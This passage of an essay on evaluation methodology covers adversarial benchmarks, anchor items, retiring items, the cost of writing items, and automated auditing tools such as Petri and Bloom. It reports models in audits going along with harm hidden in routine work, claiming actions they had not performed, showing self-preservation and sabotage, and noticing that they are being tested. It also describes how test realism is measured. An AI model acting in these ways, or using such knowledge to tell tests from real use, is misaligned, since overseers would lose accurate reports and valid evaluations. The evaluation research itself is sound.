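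Searching for failures also tends to collect odd questions. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left behind more MNLI questions on which the five human labellers disagreed. Some of these questions may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled. The problem gets worse as models improve, because faulty answer keys cause a larger share of the recorded failures. Once they cause half, a new suite built from those failures will be about half faulty.

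### Would several models make it fairer?

Kiela and colleagues suggest searching for failures in several models with different designs. In the example above, a suite made from every question that A or B fails has 180 questions. Each model fails 100 of them and scores 44%, so neither has an advantage.

But suppose model C arrives. It also fails 100 of the original 1,000 questions, sharing 20 failures with A and a different 20 with B. C fails only 40 of the 180 questions and scores 78%, which looks like a breakthrough even though C is no better than A or B. Using several adversaries allows a fair comparison among them but inflates the scores of every later model, which is a problem for a suite meant to measure progress. Kiela and colleagues accept that they can't account for future models. They expect a group of good models to be a reasonable approximation, though this isn't guaranteed.

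Phang and colleagues add that using several adversaries would require many more resources and wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels. They advise against judging how hard a test suite is by the score of the model that helped build it.

Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary benchmarks and make them harder, larger and more carefully labelled. They say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. That factor looks too high, because scores near the ceiling vary less by chance. The usual sample-size formula gives a factor of about 12. Even so, if the easier comparison needs a few thousand items, the harder one needs tens of thousands.

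They also suggest occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures of each system. This would avoid the bias, because testers would search for each model's failures separately. A and B both fail one question in ten, so a tester who picked questions at random would need about ten tries to find a failure in either.

Another way to renew a suite is to rewrite its items without looking at any model's failures, as Guan and colleagues did by renaming variables and rearranging code. GPT-4o mini had scored 90.2% on one of the original benchmarks, and the rewritten versions left more room to measure improvement. The method takes little work and doesn't penalise a model for serving as the adversary, but it can only produce new versions of old problems.

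### AI models that write the tests

Anthropic says it is interested in automated testing because evaluations take a long time to develop and can then become obsolete. In October 2025, it released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing the kind of situation to create. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. The auditor adapts to the tested model's replies and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

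Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions covering situations such as collusion between AI agents, for a total of 181. Two auditors used every seed once on each model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and recent models generally behaved better than their predecessors.

Some of that improvement is probably real, but the way people develop seeds could exaggerate it. Anthropic recommends testing draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because older models misbehave more readily. This helps show whether a seed can elicit misbehavior at all. But a researcher who keeps only the seeds that work on an old model will discard any that would work only on a newer one.

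Petri explores widely, while Bloom, a second Anthropic tool, measures how often a particular behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, runs them on the tested model and judges the results. The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. They developed these tests in only a few days.

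To check that the tests worked, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten peculiar ways. For nine of the ten, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores, although the sample was only 40 transcripts and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions based on its earlier mistakes.

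### Does the tester improve as fast as the model?

The workers who tried to fool RoBERTa were no smarter than those who had tried to fool BERT, but an AI tester gets better whenever someone replaces it with a newer model. It may still not improve fast enough to keep up. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers found that the auditor's ability limits what it can uncover. A company testing its strongest model therefore has to use a weaker auditor or let the model test itself.

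Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, provide some evidence on one part of the job, making a test look real. They showed the tested model a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the Petri transcript 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout:

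| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With extra work on each message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The auditor did better against itself than against Opus 4.8, as we would expect if testers fall behind when nobody upgrades them. But this result comes from only one auditor and four tested models. To compare how fast auditors and tested models improve, researchers would have to pair several generations of each.

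The extra work consisted of drafting four versions of each message, revising each twice and choosing the most realistic. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and made the choice, so this part of the tester improves automatically with the model it tests, but that doesn't make it reliable. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted much further from what they were supposed to examine.

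Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the software that real coding agents use. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but automated tests are not yet realistic enough for the models that most need testing.

Realism also changes what the tests find. In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed. GPT-5.5 behaved better, because much of its bad behaviour had been a drastic response to blatant situations that no longer arose. Longer ordinary audits, run on a similar budget with 235 turns instead of 30, found more concerning behaviour but in less believable conversations. Evaluators therefore have to choose between provoking more failures and provoking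 ones that are more likely to occur in real use.

Making tests subtler also has a drawback. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, recent Claude models mentioned being tested about half as often. But some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now appeared later and among more mundane material. If a model misses the opportunity, the test doesn't show that it would have resisted.

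A more capable model isn't necessarily a better tester, either. Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 excellent at simulating technical environments. But when a model had been altered to grow steadily more cheerful, GPT-5 barely brought out the habit. Its tests separated the altered model from the ordinary one by about one point on a ten-point scale, compared with about six for the other testers. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the background material an auditor receives can also affect the behavior it brings out. A change in results may therefore come from the tester rather than the model being tested.

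### Comparing scores when the tests change

Absolute scores from these tools mean little. Anthropic notes that a Petri score depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Seed sets also differ between studies, so the tool's name isn't enough to identify the test. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 default seeds. Petri 2.0 has 181, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used 149 of those. Evaluators should therefore date each version of a suite and report that date with every score. Gupta and colleagues similarly ask people to publish Bloom's full settings alongside its results.

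The most direct way to compare models tested on different versions of a suite is to run the old models on the new version. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built *Dynaboard*, a service to which developers submit their models rather than their scores, so that the models can be tested again later. Retesting works only while the old models remain available, and companies often withdraw them.

Evaluators can keep a fixed set of *anchor items* in every version of a test. If a new model does better than an old one on the same anchors, the improvement can't come from a change in the questions. The anchors have to cover a range of difficulty and stay secret. Methods that put many benchmarks on one scale use the same idea, but they link two benchmarks through models tested on both.

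Old tests are also worth keeping to catch failures that return after being fixed. Kiela and colleagues worry that testers will concentrate on the latest weakness while models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds, making progress cyclical. They recommend testing models on the examples from every round, perhaps giving more weight to recent ones.

At some point, though, an item should stop counting towards the score, and whoever decides when can influence the results. A company could retire the items its own models fail. Setting the rule in advance makes this harder, and so does giving the decision to an outsider. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that people will regard Petri's results as neutral.

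Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, offer a possible basis for such a rule. They collected the published scores of 117 models on 158 benchmarks and rated each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores, and how many capable models have reported scores on it. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked 140th. They suggest using saturated benchmarks only as basic checks.

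The overall index would make a poor retirement rule because it rewards popularity. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, came 16th despite having very little room left for scores to rise, partly because many developers still report it. One of the measures of separation is also flawed, because it counts any gap between two models that exceeds 2% of the range of scores, however few items the benchmark has. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, gets a perfect result on this measure from just four models. A better rule would use the room left and a test of whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

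### Who will write the hard questions?

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues estimated that each checked item in Adversarial NLI, an adaptive test, cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in ordinary datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but hoped the items would stay useful for longer.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the main shortage is of people who can write such items. As models improve, useful items have to get harder, so the writers must know their subject deeply, understand how models fail and be able to establish the right answer. Hiring many weaker writers mostly produces more easy questions. In the paper's model, each step up in difficulty costs more than the last. A benchmark's maker also captures only part of the value it provides to others, so private companies will spend too little on good benchmarks.

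The evidence comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. Its data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for the workers' field, credentials and experience.

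This is reasonable evidence that difficult work pays more, but it doesn't show that costs accelerate, which Esposito and Zhang assume rather than measure. The tasks also include AI training work as well as evaluation. Most AI companies could also afford a premium 28 points higher. The hours required could be a bigger expense than the premium. Maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, 300 new items would take 12,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

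AI testers can reduce that work. Bloom, for example, can produce hundreds of scenarios without anyone writing each one. But someone still has to establish what counts as a failure, which may be the hardest part when a question is at the limit of expert knowledge.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current test questions secret while publishing how an independent body writes, checks and retires them. This would let outsiders scrutinise the process without giving developers the questions.

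### One refresh in numbers

Suppose a suite has 800 items, of which 200 are anchors. The evaluators have agreed to remove an item from the score once five leading models pass it on all four tries in two successive releases. Of the other 600 items, 380 meet this condition. The evaluators keep 300 of these as regression tests and drop the other 80, which are near-duplicates. Of the 220 items that don't meet the condition, they drop 20 that have wrong answer keys and keep 200 in the score.

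They then add 200 items sampled from real requests, without looking at how any model answers them, and 100 confirmed failures found by searching against several current models. The new version has 1,000 items:

| Group | Items | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 200 | Whether a new model is better than an old one |
| Other old items still in the score | 200 | Finer differences between current models |
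| Regression tests, outside the score | 300 | Whether an old failure has returned |
| New random sample | 200 | How often the current model fails |
| New confirmed failures | 100 | What kinds of failure remain |

Last year's best model scored 80% on the old suite. This year's best model passed 156 anchors, 140 of the other old items, 190 of the random sample and 20 of the confirmed failures. Its total of 506 out of 700, or 72%, could be mistaken for a decline in ability. But on the anchors, the new model scored 78% and the old one 70%. Suppose their results differed on 40 anchors and the new model passed 28 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 60.

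The new model failed ten of the 200 randomly sampled requests, or 5%. Its true failure rate on such requests is probably between about 2% and 9%. If it passes all 300 regression tests, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of similar tests.

Testers can't estimate a failure rate from the 100 confirmed failures, because they deliberately searched for them, but they can compare how many tries the search took. If they needed 1,000 tries last year and 2,000 this year, failures have become about twice as hard to find, provided that the testers were equally skilled both times. If they switched to a better AI tester this year, they should also run the old one on the new model to see how much of the change is due to the switch.

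If the evaluators keep the same anchors, within a few years the best models will pass nearly all of those too, and the evaluators won't be able to compare new scores with earlier ones. To avoid this, they could replace 50 anchors at each refresh, after running the same models on both the outgoing and incoming items.
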